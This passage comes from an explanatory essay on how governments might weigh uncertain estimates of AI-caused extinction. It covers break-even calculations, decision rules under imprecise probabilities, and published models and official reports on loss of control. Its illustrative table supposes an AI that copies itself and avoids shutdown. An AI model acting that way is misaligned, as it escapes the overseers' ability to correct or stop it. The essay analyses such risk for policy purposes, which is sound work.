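The right-hand side is the break-even probability. This example values human extinction at $1 million for each of 8 billion people, or $8 quadrillion. The table applies the test to two hypothetical measures, using the 2022 tournament's median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

| | $100 billion measure | $10 trillion measure |
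|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
| Break-even probability | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Average net gain if the risk is 0.38% | $0.2 trillion | −$7.0 trillion |
| Average net gain if the risk is 3% | $2.3 trillion | $14.0 trillion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are above 0.125%, so both groups should support the cheaper measure. The more expensive measure would cost about a tenth of the world's yearly output. Its break-even probability lies between the two estimates, so the decision depends on which group the government believes. An unstable estimate makes a decision difficult only when the break-even probability falls inside the range of reasonable estimates.

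### The other disputed numbers

The test also depends on r and L, which are no better established than p. If the cheaper measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 1.25%, and the two groups would disagree about that measure too.

Valuing each life at $10 million would lower the expensive measure's break-even probability to 0.125%, so both groups should support it. But economists often discount future losses. At 3% a year, a loss in 2100 counts for about a ninth as much as the same loss in 2026. If each life is again valued at $1 million, discounting at this rate would raise the break-even probability to 11%, and neither group should support the measure.

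The value of r can also depend on the framework behind p. Someone who puts the risk at 3% may think AI is so hard to control that the measure would remove only 1% of that risk, a reduction of 0.03 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% but expects the measure to remove 10% of it would get a reduction of 0.038 points, and so would have slightly more reason to pay for the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. If so, r is negative for those restrictions, and no value of p can justify them on these grounds.

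### Choosing with only a range

A government might treat the risk as an imprecise probability of 0.38% to 3% and refuse to pick a single number in that range. Suppose it can choose one of the two measures or neither. For each option, the next table adds the cost to the average loss from extinction that would remain.

| Option | Total if the risk is 0.38% | Total if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $30.4 trillion | $240.0 trillion |
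| $100 billion measure | $30.2 trillion | $237.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion measure | $37.4 trillion | $226.0 trillion |

A very cautious government could judge each option by the worst probability in the range, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. All three options look worst at 3%, where the $10 trillion measure has the lowest total, so the government would choose that one. The rule's main fault is that only one end of the range matters. If an adviser persuaded the government to raise the upper end from 3% to 30%, it would pay up to $240 trillion for the same 10% reduction in risk, even if everyone still thought 30% very unlikely to be right.

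Under a more permissive rule, maximality, a government rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. It must therefore reject doing nothing, because the $100 billion measure is better at every probability in the range. But the expensive measure is better than the cheap one only if the probability is above about 1.4%, so the government may choose either measure. The rule's main fault is that it often leaves the decision open. If the range began at 0.1%, doing nothing would be permissible too. The rule would also let someone refuse both of Elga's bets and give up a certain $5.

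Another approach is to look for an option that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if it is not the best at any point. The difficulty is deciding what counts as acceptable, because two standards that both sound sensible lead to opposite choices. If an acceptable option must never do worse than doing nothing, only the $100 billion measure qualifies. If it must never fall more than $10 trillion behind the best option, only the $10 trillion measure qualifies, because the $100 billion measure falls $11.7 trillion behind at a probability of 3%.

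### Bostrom's launch dates

An analyst can also work out the best decision for many values of p and see where it changes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for seven values of P(doom) from 1% to 99%. He counts only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

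(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people discount future years of life at 3% a year.

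| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 1% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.8 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the top row, the recommendation depends on the starting risk and changes at about 44%, because discounting makes an expected 40 years worth about 18, and 1,400 years worth about 33. In the bottom row, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 1%, whether it starts at 50% or 99%. Each year of waiting divides the risk by ten, so doubling the starting risk adds less than four months to the wait.

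Two people who disagree about P(doom) could therefore agree on a delay of about two years, but only if they both expected safety research to progress very quickly. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay rises from 1.7 years under very fast progress to 142 years if research removes only 0.1% of the remaining risk each year. Nobody has measured this rate, because the system does not exist, so estimates of it also depend on the framework.

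Bostrom's most useful refinement replaces a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to tests. The planner starts by treating the seven levels of risk as equally likely. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with an 80% risk is 16 times as likely to fail as one with a 5% risk. Repeated failures delay the launch, and repeated passes bring it forward. The planner doesn't need to know P(doom) at the start, but only because the model assumes that tests separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Under screening, the results would barely change the planner's beliefs.

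Bostrom's main contribution to the break-even test is to count the deaths that a delay would allow. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence prevented all these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Someone who put the risk at 3% could justify the delay this way if they thought it would remove at least a quarter of the risk, but someone who put it at 0.38% could not. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death immediately is extremely optimistic, so a delay would lose fewer lives than this calculation suggests.

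The model has a moral weakness because it compares only averages. Killing 97% of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years would count as an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. The model also leaves out people who have not been born. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, but for many settings Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely. People who reject the model's moral assumptions could accept all its arithmetic and still want a much longer delay.

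### How much risk a planner would tolerate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth, but decline to predict P(doom) itself. In one version of the calculation, AI takes over all important decisions. If its goals suit humanity, consumption grows by up to 40% a year instead of 1.75%. If they don't, everyone dies immediately.

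The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the value of consuming an amount C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ measures aversion to risk, and when it equals 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. A consumption level of 1 has a value of zero, the same as death, and can be understood as the minimum needed to survive. With θ = 1, value grows without limit as consumption rises, but with θ = 1.5 it can never exceed 2. People whose consumption already gives them a value close to 2 therefore have little to gain from even enormous wealth and much to lose by dying.

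How close people are to that limit depends on how far their current consumption is above the minimum. The published results imply that the calculation sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, which gives it a value of 1.99 when θ = 1.5. The next table shows the published results for 30% growth and 3% discounting, alongside results recalculated with today's consumption at 50 times the minimum.

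| Aversion to risk (θ) | Tolerable risk, published | Tolerable risk at 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, in line with most of the studies they cite, and warn that their results are extremely sensitive to it. With θ = 1.5 and the published minimum, a planner who believed even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would refuse to build the AI. With the higher minimum, the same planner would build it even at the experts' 3%. The tournament's figures cover all futures up to 2100, so the risk if such AI is built would be higher than either. The choice of minimum alone changes the tolerable risk by a factor of about 30, which is more than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

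They also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk completely. With θ = 1 and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year for ever. With a 1% risk at the takeover and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the figure is about 25%. They contrast this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and conclude that humanity invests far too little in safety.

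The planner would pay a lot at a wide range of probabilities, but these are prices for removing the whole risk (r = 100%). The calculation doesn't show that safety research could do this, or how much an extra billion dollars would accomplish. Someone could accept it and still oppose a particular research programme because the programme was unlikely to work.

### Who has to prove the case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". If a measure also brings ordinary benefits worth S, such as better protection of hospitals against cyberattacks, the break-even probability falls to (C − S) / (r × L). When S is at least C, the measure is worth taking at any value of p, provided it doesn't increase the risk.

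This avoids the dispute over P(doom). But a government that adopted only such measures would reject the $100 billion measure unless it also brought $100 billion of other benefits, even though superforecasters and AI experts should both think the measure worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that neither group has justified its estimate.

They also fear that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If L included 100 trillion future people at $1 million each, the $100 billion measure would break even at a probability of one in ten million. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They say that even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk would seem to call for drastic steps such as stopping AI development.

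The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. For AI, Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger, since doing so wrongly could kill everyone.

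Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The comparison is loose, since a rate per flight is not a risk per century, but even a much higher limit would be below most published estimates. He accepts that the probabilities behind such decisions are often contested and come from expert judgement, but argues that governments must use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. He responds to the worry about tiny probabilities by saying that leading AI scientists have estimated a far larger risk. That response relies on the same kind of expert estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

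The two positions mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he wants institutions to take the risk seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with laws that restrict people's freedom. A government could use Price's standard to justify funding research into the risk, and still demand much stronger evidence before banning open AI models.

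They do conflict over restrictions that could themselves do harm, where the burden of proof may decide the outcome by itself. Nobody can show that the risk from AI is below 1 in 10 million, since even a small chance of a flaw in the argument would keep the estimate above that. Nor can anyone convince every reasonable sceptic that the risk is high enough to justify restrictions, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. Price's case for putting the whole burden on one side also weakens as the harm from a mistaken restriction grows. An emergency room can accept false alarms because they do patients relatively little harm, but restrictions could have victims, such as the people in Bostrom's model who die waiting for better medicine.

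### How official bodies proceed

Governments have started to prepare for these risks without agreeing on a probability. The most prominent official assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), comes from more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

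Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts differ greatly on how likely this is, and that managing the danger could require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Each government therefore has to decide for itself how much preparation a disputed risk justifies.

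South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review written with such bodies in mind, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It advises policymakers to treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring and not as an upper limit on the risk. Without that advice, policymakers could easily mistake weak evidence for a danger for evidence that the danger is small.

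American terrorism insurance is an older official precedent for estimating losses from disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from imagined attacks. One scenario specified a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. The insurers could estimate the damage if the attack happened without agreeing on how likely it was.

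Carpenter and his co-authors propose a regular exercise of this kind for advanced AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, insurance specialists would separately estimate their probabilities and costs, and officials would receive a summary. This could help with incomplete lists of causes, which undermined the reactor and Shuttle estimates. Spelling out a vague fear in detail may also reveal steps that make it less plausible. But the specialists would still need a reference class and a prior to turn a scenario into a probability, so the exercise is better suited to estimating L and finding measures that might work than to settling p.

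### What a published estimate should state

An official can apply the break-even test only to a clearly defined event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence gradually while remaining alive and prosperous, so evidence that it might happen is not evidence of extinction. The paper gives no probability for any of the three outcomes, but an author who gives one should say which outcome it covers.

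The estimate should also state its time horizon and assumptions, including the precautions people are expected to take. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for explaining its method and evidence, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that publish only combined figures. They also cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can deserve different responses, depending partly on how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions vary. Giving a range along with a best guess conveys some of this.

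Finally, the author should say what evidence would change the estimate and by how much. All of this takes little space, as an invented example shows.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of every human |
| Time horizon | By the end of 2100 |
| Assumptions | No major new laws on AI; starting estimate based on past inventions and new species |
| Range | Best guess 1%; other reasonable frameworks give 0.2% to 5% |
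| What would change it | A finding by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown (10% likely) would raise the best guess to 4%; no such finding would lower it to 0.7% |

The last row is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a 10% chance of 4% and a 90% chance of about 0.7% average to 1%. An official could see from it that the whole range lies above 0.125%, the break-even probability for the $100 billion measure. For the $10 trillion measure, the best guess of 1% is below the 1.25% needed, but the range extends well above it, so a finding in 2030 could change the decision. The official would therefore have a reason to delay any part of that measure that could wait until then with little extra risk.
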